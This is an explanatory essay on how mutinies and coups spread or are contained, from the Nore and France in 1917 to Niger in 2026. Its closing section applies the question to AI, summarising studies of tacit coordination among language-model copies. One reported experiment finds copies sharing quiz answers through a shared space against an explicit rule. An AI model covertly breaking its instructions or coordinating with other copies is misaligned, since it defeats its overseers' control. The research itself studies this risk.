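The numbers are invented, but they show why the council worked so hard to control the news. A crew that doesn't know about the pardon will stay in a mutiny that will probably fail. The oath also helped keep men in the mutiny, because taking it was a hanging offence and a man who had sworn it under pressure could not be sure the navy would believe he had been pressured.

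The crews' decisions also depended on one another. If ten ships mutiny and each crew judges the chance of victory by the share of ships still taking part, a crew that expects punishment will stay until eight others have left, one that trusts the pardon will leave after four, and one that also knows about the pay rise will leave after three. This reverse cascade can begin with a single ship whose crew never much wanted to join.

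Waiting too long to leave was dangerous, since the navy was sure to hang somebody and most likely to choose from the crews that had held out. Edward Brenton, a lieutenant on one of the ships, later wrote that the departures made the seamen doubt one another, until every man "sought, by indirect means, to make his peace". At Spithead no crew left, so none had to worry about being the last to hold out.

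### What the logbooks show

Pfaff and colleagues tested this explanation using the ships' logbooks, which show the day each of the 33 ships joined the mutiny, the day it left and the day, if any, when someone read the pardon to the crew. They used the resulting 671 daily observations to estimate how various conditions changed a ship's risk of leaving on a given day if it had not already left.

| Condition | Daily risk of leaving |
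|---|---|
| The crew has heard the pardon | 2.8 times as high |
| One more ship has already left | 17% higher |
| Activists make up ten percentage points more of the crew | About 47% lower |
| Irishmen make up ten percentage points more of the crew | About 93% higher |

After ten departures, a ship's risk of leaving was nearly five times as high as before the first. Pfaff and colleagues found no clear link between that risk and the size of the crew, the share of men the navy had forced to serve, or the share who had sailed together before. The last result is surprising, because friendship among shipmates is a common explanation for solidarity. But friendship could also work against the wider mutiny. The *Clyde* and the *San Fiorenzo* both had long-serving captains and very few deserters, and their crews seem to have been more attached to their own ships than to the fleet.

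The pardon result is the most useful one, but officers did not choose at random where to read the pardon. A captain who could assemble his men and address them, as Cunningham did, probably commanded a crew that was already wavering. Pfaff and colleagues saw no such pattern in the logs. The Yarmouth ships are harder to reconcile with the pardon result, because their admiral had officers explain the Spithead settlement to the crews and many crews mutinied anyway.

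The estimated effect of earlier departures may be too large. Thirteen ships left on a single day near the end, when food was short everywhere and the channel markers were gone. These conditions affected all the crews, and some would presumably have given up even without seeing other ships leave. The figure for activists is the least certain of the four. It is also based on the men whom officers later named for prosecution, and officers whose crews held out to the end may have named more men.

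### Why French soldiers did not march on Paris

The French mutinies of 1917 involved far more men than the Nore, but the government survived them comfortably. On 16 April General Robert Nivelle opened an offensive that he had promised would end the war. It failed, and on 29 April units resting behind the front began refusing to return to the trenches. Recent estimates reported by the website Chemin des Dames (2017) put the number of mutineers between 59,000 and 88,000, in 68 infantry divisions. Many of these divisions had little trouble. History Learning Site gives the historian Guy Pedroncini's breakdown, in which 17 of the 68 had only one incident and 11 fell into his two most serious categories.

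The mutinies spread partly by example. Loez, in *Improviser l'indiscipline*, describes a soldier arrested for shouting "long live the 118th", a regiment that had mutinied, and saying that everyone should do the same. The commander of another regiment blamed its troubles on contact with a neighbouring unit and on men passing through from two more. Direct experience of the failed attack mattered less than it might seem, although the units that had not fought in it had also heard that it had failed. According to Kaufmann's (2011) review of Loez's book *14-18. Les refus de la guerre. Une histoire des mutins*, only 22 of the 85 affected units had taken part in the attack.

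Some mutineers talked of going to Paris to confront the politicians, but none of these plans came to much, and Loez's account suggests why. Men usually refused in the evening, just before they were due to move up, because protest was almost impossible once they were in the trenches facing the Germans. They did not know exactly what other mutinous units were doing, and they had no newspaper or meeting hall. Most outbreaks lasted a few hours, and the largest, in the 5th Division, was over within three days. By then the army had usually moved, arrested or dispersed the men involved.

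Granting leave was especially effective because it gave the soldiers something they had demanded and broke up the groups of friends who had mutinied together. In Kiel, however, sailors who went home on leave spread the revolution, perhaps because they had left a town their side already controlled. A French soldier on leave had usually seen his own regiment's protest fail.

It is less clear that the lack of leaders held the French back. The 217th regiment elected delegates and held a camp for more than ten days under its own strict discipline. That was the longest mutiny of the year, so organisation probably helped the men last, but they still stayed in their camp.

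### Were the soldiers bargaining?

The historian Leonard Smith argues that the French soldiers never wanted to bring down the state. In *Remobilizing the citizen-soldier through the French army mutinies of 1917* (1997), he writes that they treated their officers with respect almost everywhere, even while disobeying them, and did not turn to violent resistance. *Execution of a Mutineer at Verdun* (Roads to the Great War, 2023) summarises his view that they wanted an alternative to both suicidal attacks and sitting in the trenches indefinitely. On this view they were bargaining over how to fight. A march on Paris would have left the front open to the Germans, which few of them wanted. In The Independent's view, most would have gone back to the trenches if the Germans had attacked.

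General Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle in mid-May, gave them much of what they asked for. In a directive of 19 May he promised not to squander their lives, according to WWI Today, and said tanks, aircraft and heavy guns would bring victory. The army then stayed mostly on the defensive until the summer of 1918. Pétain also punished the mutineers. Military courts passed 629 death sentences, but historians disagree about how many the army carried out. The Independent gives 75, while Connexions' *French Army Mutinies (1917)* reports that Pedroncini could firmly document 43 and that another historian, Denis Rolland, estimates about 30. By any of these counts, the army shot fewer than one mutineer in 700.

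Smith's argument fits the soldiers' restraint better than it fits what they said. By his own account, they expressed bitterness about the war as a whole more often than about a particular commander or situation. Pétain could offer leave and fewer attacks, but not peace. His concessions may have worked because they satisfied the least committed men. Soldiers who mainly wanted leave could drop out, which left fewer men to join those who wanted the war to end. Some soldiers also expected others to end the war for them. Loez quotes a letter reporting that rumours that revolution had begun and shops were burning made everyone sing with hope.

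The timing doesn't prove that the concessions ended the mutinies. Loez dates the worst month from 15 May to 15 June, so most of it came after Pétain's promise. Soldiers may have waited to see whether he meant it. But leave, arrests and a quieter front all came within a few weeks of one another, and nobody can tell how much each contributed to ending the mutinies.

Modest demands probably keep a mutiny small only if the authorities can meet them and the men believe they will be safe afterwards. At Spithead the men trusted the king's pardon and ended their mutiny. The Kiel sailors began by demanding their comrades' release but went on to demand much more, partly because they could not trust an amnesty from their admirals.

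### Mutinies that stayed on one ship

Famous mutinies are a poor guide to ordinary ones, so Hechter and colleagues studied 62 mutinies on Royal Navy ships between 1740 and 1820. They left out Spithead and the Nore because those crews were influencing one another. For comparison, they randomly drew 284 cases in which a ship went a year without a mutiny, and used the 179 whose records were complete enough.

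The comparison matters because a historian who reads only about mutinies will find flogging and bad food in most of them, but won't learn how common these were on ships without mutinies. Hechter and colleagues found no link between mutiny and crowding, service abroad or impressment (forced service in the navy). Seamen seem to have accepted these as part of the job. They were much more likely to mutiny after something had gone wrong on their own ship.

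| On board | Odds of mutiny |
|---|---|
| Ten percentage points more of the crew are sick | About 8 times as high |
| The captain has cut rations | About 7 times as high |
| The ship has had an accident | About 5 times as high |

Hechter and colleagues argue that a sudden shared threat helps a crew act together because it affects everyone at once and gives them something to rally around. But a threat confined to one ship, such as a fever, gives other crews no reason to rebel, which may explain why many mutinies don't spread. In 1797, by contrast, the whole navy was on the same pay scale, so crews on different ships shared a grievance. The researchers' data can't be used to test this explanation because they leave out the two mutinies that spread most widely.

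The conditions that start a mutiny may also differ from those that keep it going. Crews with more Irishmen were more likely to mutiny, but at the Nore they gave up sooner. Pfaff and colleagues suspect that hostility between English and Irish sailors made it harder for these crews to stick together.

Most of these crews wanted to negotiate. Forty-five of the 62 mutinies resembled strikes, and only 17 were attempts to escape the service. About two-thirds took place in harbours or anchorages, where senior officers were within reach. The men won at least one of their demands in about half the cases, but in more than two-thirds the navy hanged or severely flogged some of the men. At least one mutiny in six must have ended with both a concession and a harsh punishment. This would have made sense if the navy wanted to satisfy most of the crew and still frighten anyone who might lead the next mutiny.

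### When nobody can speak for the soldiers

*Tactical Communication* (Dwyer, 2015) reviewed 66 mutinies in West and Central Africa from 1960 to 2012 and found that the soldiers used very similar tactics, most of which served to open talks with people in power. In *Events in Ivory Coast last week were a textbook case of mutiny* (The Monkey Cage, 2017), Dwyer describes the January 2017 revolt in Côte d'Ivoire as typical.

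Later events there show how hard it is to make a deal last. The government settled with the January mutineers, and some months later their spokesman, Sergeant Fofana, announced that they would give up the money they were still owed. Thousands of soldiers promptly returned to the streets. Schiel and colleagues report that the government eventually promised about $19,000 each to some 8,500 men, in a country where income per person was about $1,400. In December, soldiers from the January mutiny rebelled again over unpaid bonuses.

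Fofana could start negotiations, but he could not commit the other soldiers to a compromise. The council at the Nore had a similar problem with crews that were ready to settle separately. At Spithead the delegates could deliver what they promised, so the government had a reason to negotiate with them. In Niger in August 2026 the mutineers never made a public statement, so other garrisons had no demand to support and the government had no offer to answer. A mutiny is harder to join and harder to settle when nobody is recognised as speaking for it. The difficulty of joining slows the mutiny, but without a settlement it can continue or start again, as in Côte d'Ivoire.

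A stalled mutiny may still make a later coup attempt more likely. Schiel and colleagues estimate that the yearly chance of a coup attempt in an African country is about 2.1% one year after a mutiny and about 1% ten years after. The Broker's *Bringing stability elsewhere, taking instability home* reports that Dwyer's data show no such link. Schiel and colleagues' own result also becomes statistically uncertain once they account for earlier coup attempts. Officers could learn from a mutiny how much their colleagues resent the government, but the mutiny could equally be a sign of problems that would have led to a coup anyway.

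### The mutinies nobody counted

Estimates of how often mutinies spread are probably too high, because small ones leave few records. Suppose 100 mutinies begin and 10 reach a second garrison. If historians find all 10 but only 30 of the other 90, they will calculate that 25% of mutinies spread, although the true figure is 10%.

The definition of a mutiny can leave some small mutinies out of the data. *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* (Johnson, 2021) presents a worldwide list, and *Military mutinies and defections* (Global Military Justice Reform, 2024) quotes its rule that at least 12 soldiers must take part. This rule sensibly excludes a few soldiers acting on their own, but it also excludes any mutiny that ended before a twelfth soldier joined.

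Lists of mutinies omit many larger ones too. Dwyer's book lists 71 mutinies in West and Central Africa between 1960 and 2014. Schiel and colleagues searched the same countries and years and found 35 that the book did not include. Jonathan Powell, who worked on their list, has announced a new version with more than 100 additional mutinies. A few may come from the extra years it covers, up to 2024, but he says that earlier versions omitted a large number.

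Even the French mutinies are hard to count. Ducoulombier (2010), reviewing Loez's book, reports that Loez found 27 mutinies that earlier historians had missed, for a total of 111. Loez also set aside about a hundred incidents that others had counted, because almost nothing is known about them. Some protests ended within minutes when an officer intervened. We know of one because the officer, Captain Béthouart, became a general and described in his memoirs how he had talked a crowd of angry gunners into returning to the front. Officers who failed had less reason to write about their attempts, and the gunners left no account.

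Johnson's list can also miss the mutinies that went furthest, because it excludes any attempt to replace the head of government. Schiel and colleagues include such cases if they began with other aims. They report that 5% of African mutinies grew into coups, but that figure is probably too high, because mutinies that end in the barracks are much easier to miss than those that turn into coups.

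## How do rulers keep their forces from moving together?

Rulers who fear their own soldiers usually act long before a mutiny starts. The measures they take to make a coup harder are called coup-proofing. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) described the practice in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers there gave the posts that mattered most in a coup to relatives and members of their own community. They built a second army beside the regular one, ran several security agencies that spied on the army and on one another, and spent heavily on all of it.

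These measures can work even if soldiers dislike the government. An officer who wants to stage a coup needs colleagues he can talk to, troops who will follow him and some reason to think the rest of the army will go along, and each measure takes away a different one of these.

| Method | Link it cuts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate communications | Between neighbouring commanders | Units can't help one another in battle |
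| Rotation of commanders | Between a commander and his troops | He never gets to know them |
| Informers | Between a plotter and the colleagues he must approach | Officers denounce innocent rivals |
| Pay | Between a grievance and the willingness to take risks over it | The money has to last |
| Recruitment by kinship or ethnicity | Between favoured units and the rest of the army | Excluded groups have a reason to rebel |
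| Purges | Between suspected officers and the troops they command | Officers who expect to be next may strike first |
| Rival forces | Between controlling the army and controlling the state | The rival force can stage its own coup |
| Foreign troops | Between the army's expectations and the ruler's survival | Their own government may keep them out of the fight |

### Making plots harder to organise

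A ruler can keep his officers from acting together without stopping all talk among them. The four battalion commanders who talked in a ring could not act, because no three of them had all talked to one another. A ruler gets much the same result by making commanders report separately to the palace and get permission before they meet. After the American invasion of 2003, captured Iraqi commanders said that Saddam Hussein had kept them from coordinating with neighbouring units.

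Informers make it dangerous to discuss a plot. If one officer in ten would report it, a plotter who has to approach five colleagues has a 59% chance that none of them will report him. If he has to approach ten, the chance falls to 35%. Rotating officers between posts makes recruiting harder still, because a plotter has to start again among strangers each time he moves. Officers who aren't loyal also report treasonable remarks, because they can't tell whether the speaker is plotting or testing them, and reporting is the safe choice.

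These methods work best against large conspiracies. They work less well against a small group that plans to act first and win over the rest of the army afterward, which is how the plotters Singh describes "make a fact."

### Making officers less willing to join

Pay gives an officer more to lose. Suppose the officer in the first example, whose cut-off was 60%, gets a pay rise worth 2 that he will lose only if he joins a failed coup. His loss in that case rises from 6 to 8, which raises his cut-off to 67%. Late pay has the opposite effect.

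Family or sectarian ties to the ruler can greatly raise an officer's cut-off. He may expect the next government to dismiss or kill him no matter how early he changes sides. If he would suffer equally under the plotters whether he helped or opposed them, he has nothing to gain from joining, so his cut-off is 100%.

Purges are riskier, because the officers who remain may conclude that loyalty won't protect them, as sepoys did when the British disarmed regiments in 1857. Jun Koga Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017) that dictators therefore purge when their rivals are temporarily too weak to retaliate, for example just after a successful coup. If so, a purge is a poor sign that a ruler feels threatened, because he may avoid dismissing anyone when he is most afraid.

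### Rival forces

Counterbalancing is a form of coup-proofing in which a ruler keeps rival armed forces outside the regular army's chain of command, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia. Like an organisation that buys AI systems from several suppliers, the ruler hopes that whatever turns one force against him will leave another unaffected. A chief of staff may win over all the army's commanders in one meeting, but the head of the guard won't be there. Quinlivan pointed out that the rival force only has to hold off the disloyal units near the capital, not defeat the whole army.

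Erica De Bruin tested whether counterbalancing the army with rival forces works in *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) and a book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data she had collected on the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. De Bruin argues that this is partly because members of the rival force resist to protect their own privileges and jobs, which they stand to lose if the army takes over. But she found no good evidence that established rival forces deter officers from attempting coups, and an attempt was more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force.

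Suppose, as an invented example, that a ruler faces a 10% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so his yearly chance of falling is 5%. A guard that cuts the success rate to 30% would reduce this to 3%. But if creating the guard doubles the chance of an attempt in the first year, his risk that year is 6%, or 10% if the guard isn't ready to fight yet. The guard makes him safer only after the first year, if he survives it. A ruler therefore has reason to build a guard while the army is weak or content, just as Sudduth's dictators have reason to time their purges.

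A separate guard can help protect a ruler from the army, but it can also cause resentment. In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah took his guard regiment out of the army's command and equipped it better than the rest of the army, which army officers resented. When they staged a coup in 1966, the guard at Flagstaff House fought them for hours before it lost.

The success rate could also fall without making rulers any safer. Suppose officers make ten attempts and five succeed. If new guards anger officers into making ten more attempts with no chance of success, the success rate drops from 50% to 25%, but five rulers still lose power. This is a plausible worry about new guards, but less so about established ones, because De Bruin did not find that established guards provoked more attempts.

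### Why protected governments can look weak

Some estimates, including those of Baker and colleagues, link coup-proofing to weaker governments. The rulers in most danger have the most reason to use coup-proofing, so this link need not mean that it fails. Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer make a similar point in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (2003) when they distinguish a government's underlying risk of a coup from the coups it suffers. They trace that risk to weak civil society, low legitimacy and recent coups. A government at high risk may have no coups for years because it takes precautions.

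In this invented example, rival forces cut the success rate of coups from 60% to 40% against shaky governments and from 20% to 10% against secure ones.

| | Shaky governments | Secure governments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a rival force | 32 of 80 attempts succeed | 2 of 20 succeed | 34 of 100 succeed |
| Without one | 12 of 20 attempts succeed | 16 of 80 succeed | 28 of 100 succeed |

Shaky governments are more likely to counterbalance, or set up rival forces, so the totals alone make those forces seem to help plotters. Comparing governments that were equally shaky to begin with would solve this, but it is hard because nobody has good measures of what officers think of their president. Any error of this kind would make counterbalancing look less useful than it is, so it can't explain De Bruin's finding that coups against governments that counterbalance fail more often.

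### The cost in war

Coup-proofing often cuts the links an army needs in battle. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares North and South Vietnam, and Iraq and Iran, to show how much an army's performance in battle depends on promotion, training, command and the flow of information. For much of the Iran–Iraq war, Saddam promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training and kept decisions in Baghdad. After serious defeats in 1986, he relaxed these controls for part of his forces, chiefly the Republican Guard, and in April 1988 those forces recaptured the Faw peninsula in about two days.

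The comparison is useful because the country and the ruler stayed the same. But by 1988 Iran was exhausted and Iraq was using chemical weapons on a large scale, so the change in Saddam's methods can't be the only reason Iraq did better.

Coup-proofing can also trade the risk of a coup for the risk of a civil war. Philip Roessler argues in *The Enemy Within* (2011) that African rulers have made this trade knowingly. A ruler who excludes a rival ethnic group from power removes its leaders from the offices and barracks where they could plan a coup. They can still raise a rebellion at home, but they would start it much further from the palace.

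Rival forces can lead to war more directly. De Bruin warns that a force with a strong reason to resist a coup may turn the coup into a long fight. In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, partly as protection against the army. Their commander joined the generals who removed Bashir in 2019, and in April 2023 the army and the Rapid Support Forces went to war. Soldiers probably dread fighting each other less when they are recruited, trained and housed separately.

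### Niger's two armies

A guard strong enough to stop a coup can also carry one out. General Abdourahamane Tiani had commanded Niger's presidential guard for twelve years, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). On 26 July 2023 the guard seized President Mohamed Bazoum in his palace. Aksar and Balima reported in *Niger president reportedly held by guards but aides say uprising ‘in vain’* that the presidency had warned that the army was ready to attack the guard. Instead, the army command endorsed the coup the next day, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces. France had about 1,500 soldiers in the country but did not use them to rescue Bazoum.

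As ruler, Tiani gave the guard the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units fought affiliates of al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) counts 1,266 deaths in the security forces between the coup and July 2026, or about 33 a month. The average over the three years before 2023 was nine. The insurgents had also grown stronger, so nobody can say how many of these deaths resulted from favouring the guard.

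Frontline soldiers had already disobeyed several times. In 2025, mutineers at Termit detained senior officers who had flown in to negotiate with them, Salah Ben Hammou notes in an article republished by Polity. Janes adds that garrisons at Téra and Filingué refused missions that year, and that in July 2026 a unit in the capital, Niamey, refused to leave for the front. These incidents showed the government which units were unhappy, and showed those units that others were unhappy too.

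### What is established about 29 August 2026

Shooting began in Niamey, Niger's capital, around midnight on the night of 28 August. Mutineers held Base 101, the military air base at the city's airport, for much of the next day, and fighting reached the area of the presidential palace. State television and radio briefly went off the air. Two security sources and a diplomat told Reuters that loyalist forces appeared to have secured the palace by 10 a.m. local time, while the area around the airport was still contested (*Rival factions stand off in Niger capital after mutineers attack airport, presidency*, 2026).

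The presidential guard stayed loyal. New Vision reports that the guard beat back an assault on the palace, and Janes mentions a funeral for three guard members. According to allAfrica's *Des dizaines d'arrestations parmi les soldats mutinés, retour au calme à Niamey* (2026), some mutineers surrendered on Saturday after long negotiations, and the guard attacked the rest early that evening with armoured vehicles. State television then showed nearly a hundred prisoners. The government published no death toll in the days that followed.

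Russian forces helped to retake the base. Russia's foreign ministry, its ambassador in Niamey, and unnamed diplomatic and security sources cited by news agencies all said so. The troops belonged to Africa Corps, a Kremlin-controlled paramilitary force. Associated Press' *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that it has 200 to 300 troops in Niger. Several outlets also report that armed drones were used, but this is slightly less certain because it rests mainly on unnamed sources. In Reuters' *Niger, with Russia’s help, regains control of key airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026), one source says that the drones killed some mutineers, and another says that at least one strike helped to force a surrender.

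The mutineers never issued a public statement. Janes mentions a message to state television, purportedly from a captain in a parachute battalion, which said that special-operations troops had carried out most of the attack. The message reads more like an accusation than a claim of responsibility. Janes must also have the date wrong, because it says the message was published on 1 August, four weeks before the fighting.

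### What analysts infer

The mutineers' aim is inferred from their targets. Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) notes that the palace, the broadcaster and the airport are the three usual coup targets in the region. The defence minister called the affair a "mouvement d'humeur", roughly an outburst of bad temper, but he had an obvious interest in playing it down. The paper also suggests that the soldiers may have changed their aims during the night, as the mutineers in Mali did in 2012.

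The order of the attacks would help to settle this, but accounts differ. The Associated Press reported that the shooting started at the airport, where the defence ministry said soldiers had taken comrades hostage. Janes reported that it started at the palace and the broadcaster, and that the attackers retreated to the base after the guard repelled them. On Janes' account, the attackers first went for the places that plotters need in order to look like winners. If the Associated Press is right, a dispute at the base could have grown into something larger.

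Wassim Nasr, a researcher at the Soufan Center, told the Associated Press that the mutineers outnumbered the guards sent to retake the base, and that it was unclear who was in control until the Russians stepped in. State television reported "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", which fits his account but doesn't confirm it. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* says that some army units hesitated and that one battalion reportedly refused to attack the base, but it names neither the battalion nor a source. It also cautions that hesitation may not have meant support for the rebels. The units could have been waiting to see what happened, or their officers could have refused to shoot at comrades.

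### The units on the road

Reuters quoted a security source and the researcher Yvan Guichaoua as saying that soldiers from Ouallam, Téra and Dosso took part in the mutiny. On the day itself, Reuters could not establish how many of the mutineers' allies had entered Niamey or where they were.

The Egmont Institute gives the fullest account of what happened to the support the mutineers sought from outside Niamey. It says that reinforcements were either stopped on the way or set out too late to affect the fighting, but it doesn't say which units these were, how large they were or who stopped them. Some of the soldiers whom reporters described as moving towards Niamey may have been the same ones who started the attack.

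The three towns are roughly 90 to 160 kilometres from Niamey in a straight line. A column that set out when the shooting started could probably have arrived by morning if the road was clear. If units left too late, they may not have known the plan or may have waited to hear who was winning. Either would suggest that the mutineers had failed to coordinate with their supporters. But a loyal garrison blocking the road could also have delayed them, and no published account shows which happened.

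Rumours spread about other forces too. The Sahel Brief's *Sahel Morning Brief* (2026) reports that the gendarmerie denied social media claims that its high command was involved in the revolt. The denial proves little about the gendarmerie's loyalty, but officers who heard the rumours had reason to wonder how far the revolt had spread.

### Silence, the guard or the Russians?

The guard probably determined the outcome of the first night. It kept the mutineers out of the palace, apparently before the Russians joined the fighting, so Tiani was still alive and free when other commanders woke up. In 2023, those commanders had learned that the guard already held the president, and endorsing the coup was the easiest way to avoid a battle. This time, anyone trying to remove Tiani would have had to fight the guard.

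The Russians mattered most at the base, where the mutineers held out for hours. Most accounts credit Africa Corps with ending the standoff. They may overstate its role, because Russia's ambassador had good reason to advertise his country's usefulness and some of the mutineers surrendered after negotiations. Even so, if Nasr is right about the numbers, the guard might have needed much longer to end the standoff alone. A longer siege would have given units outside Niamey time to arrive and hesitant ones time to reconsider. Nasr also remarked that full-scale repression is easier for "a foreign force". Russian drone operators had no comrades on the base and did not expect to serve under whoever won.

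Algeria's help came too late to affect the outcome. APS published the announcement, *On instructions of President Tebboune, Algeria dispatches two fighter jet patrols*, on Sunday evening, when the fighting was over. An analyst quoted in New Lines Magazine's *The Real Coup in Niger Was Algeria's* (2026) called the flight of four fighters a show of support and "technically not an intervention".

It is harder to judge how much the mutineers' silence hurt them. Discontented soldiers elsewhere had no leader to follow, no demand to support and no claim that the government had fallen. They could, however, hear state television announce that security forces had "contained this disturbance". The coordination account predicts that waiting units will stay where they are in this situation. The mutineers' failure to hold the broadcaster can't fully explain their silence, because a colonel in Madagascar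 had started a successful revolt ten months earlier with a video on social media.

But the mutineers' silence may have been a result of their failure as well as a cause of it. If they had planned to speak once they held the palace, they would have had little to announce after the guard drove them off, and few officers would have believed a claim of victory while the guard still held the palace. To find out whether a statement would have mattered, a researcher would need to ask the officers who hesitated what they had heard and when. Until someone does, there is much better evidence that the guard and the Russians contributed to the failure than that silence did.

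### After the mutiny

On 11 September Tiani dismissed the head of the armed forces, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, whom he had appointed after the 2023 coup. Deutsche Welle's *Les purges et la répression de l'après-mutinerie* (2026) relays a report that Barmou was under house arrest, and notes that the government gave no reason for dismissing him. The dismissal looks like a punishment, but nobody has shown publicly that he took part in the mutiny.

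Replacing a general does little for soldiers who are short of ammunition. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies says Tiani must purge the units he suspects while relying on them to fight the jihadists. If he brings more troops to Niamey to protect himself, he will weaken the front, and heavy losses there were the mutineers' most likely grievance. Janes expects officers to try again but thinks the guard and the Russians make success less likely.

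## Do AI systems act together without being told to?

Much of coup-proofing works by cutting the links between officers. This may be less useful against AI systems, because two copies of the same model can make the same choice with no link between them. A language model produces text, and its weights, which are numbers set in training, determine what it produces. Copies are running instances with the same weights, so they will often give the same answer to the same question, much as ten unpaid garrisons may mutiny on the same day without hearing from one another.

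*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on games in which players score only if they match a partner they can't talk to. The questions came from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one question, the options are five times of the week, including Monday morning and Saturday night. Players had to pick an option they liked, guess what a partner had picked, or try to match a partner who was also trying to match them.

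### Measuring agreement

The coordination index is the chance that two players drawn at random made the same choice. Suppose ten players choose among the five times. Six pick Saturday night, three pick Friday lunchtime and one picks Monday morning. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one player and then another. In 6 × 5 = 30 of these draws, both players picked Saturday night, and in 3 × 2 = 6, both picked Friday lunchtime. The player who picked Monday morning matches nobody, so the index is 36/90, or 0.4.

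If *n* players choose and *m*ⱼ of them pick option *j*, the index is the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1)/[*n*(*n* − 1)] over all options. Aharon and colleagues multiply this by the number of options, so the ten players score 2. Players who choose at random score about 1 on average, and players who all pick the same one of five options score 5.

The table gives average scores for people and for two families of models, Llama and Qwen, with each family playing only among its own members.

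| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When people picked without trying to match each other, they agreed hardly more often than chance, but they agreed much more often when they tried. The models agreed about twice as often as chance even without trying to match, and trying increased their agreement only a little.

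Using models from one family raised the scores because their answers varied less. When Aharon and colleagues pooled several families, the models still did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. The paper is inconsistent about how single families compared with people in Nottingham. According to its text, people still did better at matching, but in its averages Llama scored higher than people and Qwen only slightly lower.

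### Where the models failed

The models did worst where people relied on a cue from their own culture. Most people trying to pick the same time as a partner chose Saturday night from five options, while the models split between two answers. When the researchers told each model that it and its partner were from Nottingham, nearly all chose Saturday night too.

That instruction did not always help. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, but the models tended to choose whichever came first in the list, even with the cultural prompt. When told to choose the odd one out, almost all the models chose Ontario, the only Canadian option. The models could therefore agree very well with one another and still fail to match the choices of the people they might have to work with.

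More reasoning did not improve coordination either in the two models whose reasoning level could be adjusted. The larger model often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. At its highest reasoning level, it sometimes picked the year 1978 because Nottingham's football club won the league that year, while people were more likely to choose 2000.

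### Agreement without a reason to agree

A second experiment separates agreement that comes from a model's design from agreement it reaches by trying to match. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things like a city, a colour or a positive number. Some had no reason to match anyone, some earned a reward for matching a partner, and some earned one for differing.

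| Share of pairs giving the same answer | No reason to match | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The reward for matching raised agreement by 17 percentage points among people and 14 among copies. The copies' large lead over people therefore comes mostly from answers they would have given anyway, which match because of a common cause. But the copies also looked for focal points. When asked for any positive number, the models said "1" in about 6% of cases where they had no reason to match, and in 79% where they did.

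Copies of the same model were much worse than people at choosing different answers from each other. In their written reasoning, they often correctly concluded that they should choose something obscure, but they then tended to choose the same obscure thing. Agreement fell to 12% when Ballestero and colleagues told each model to write a long list of answers and pick one at random, so the models could do better than they did without that instruction.

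### When everyone must choose alike at once

High agreement between two copies doesn't guarantee that a large group will agree. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which agents (models that take actions as well as answer questions) must collect a set of targets without communicating. In one version, they can take a target only if every agent selects it in the same step.

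Two copies using a common method of reasoning completed this version 97% of the time. When Yuan and colleagues showed one copy the targets in reverse order, the pair never completed it. Each copy had been choosing the item that stood out in its own list, so their agreement depended on seeing identical lists. With different lists, they lacked a shared focal point despite having the same disposition, like soldiers who hear different broadcasts.

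Larger teams also did worse with all six existing methods the researchers tried. If each agent independently picks the right target with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* of them do is *pᴺ*. At 90% each, two agents both succeed 81% of the time, and five all succeed 59% of the time. A new method, in which each agent works out a common plan from the scene, stayed close to perfect from two agents to five, so the decline isn't inevitable.

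When an agent needs to match only one partner, having more potential partners raises its chance of doing so. If it has a 20% chance of matching any given partner, its chance of matching at least one of eight is 83%.

### Copies that were not supposed to share

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to disobedience. Copies of a model took a four-question quiz, and each copy received only half the answers. The copies could all write in a shared space, but their instructions forbade them to share answers or use anyone else's. The instructions didn't say that the others were copies. The answers were random numbers, so no copy could have known a missing one from its training.

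The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer gave the right one after seeing it from another copy. The number in each model's name below is its size in billions of parameters (weights).

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% |
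| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% |

Copies of Qwen3-8B that had an answer shared it about 90% of the time at every group size, so these rates don't show that each copy became more willing to break the rule as its group grew. In a larger group, a copy had more chances to match another copy that had shared.

Tan and colleagues also ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule. More capable models did not share more. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rule, but they passed on answers in 55% of cases when there was no rule, so they were able to coordinate and had been obeying it. Two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly used the shared space even without the rule.

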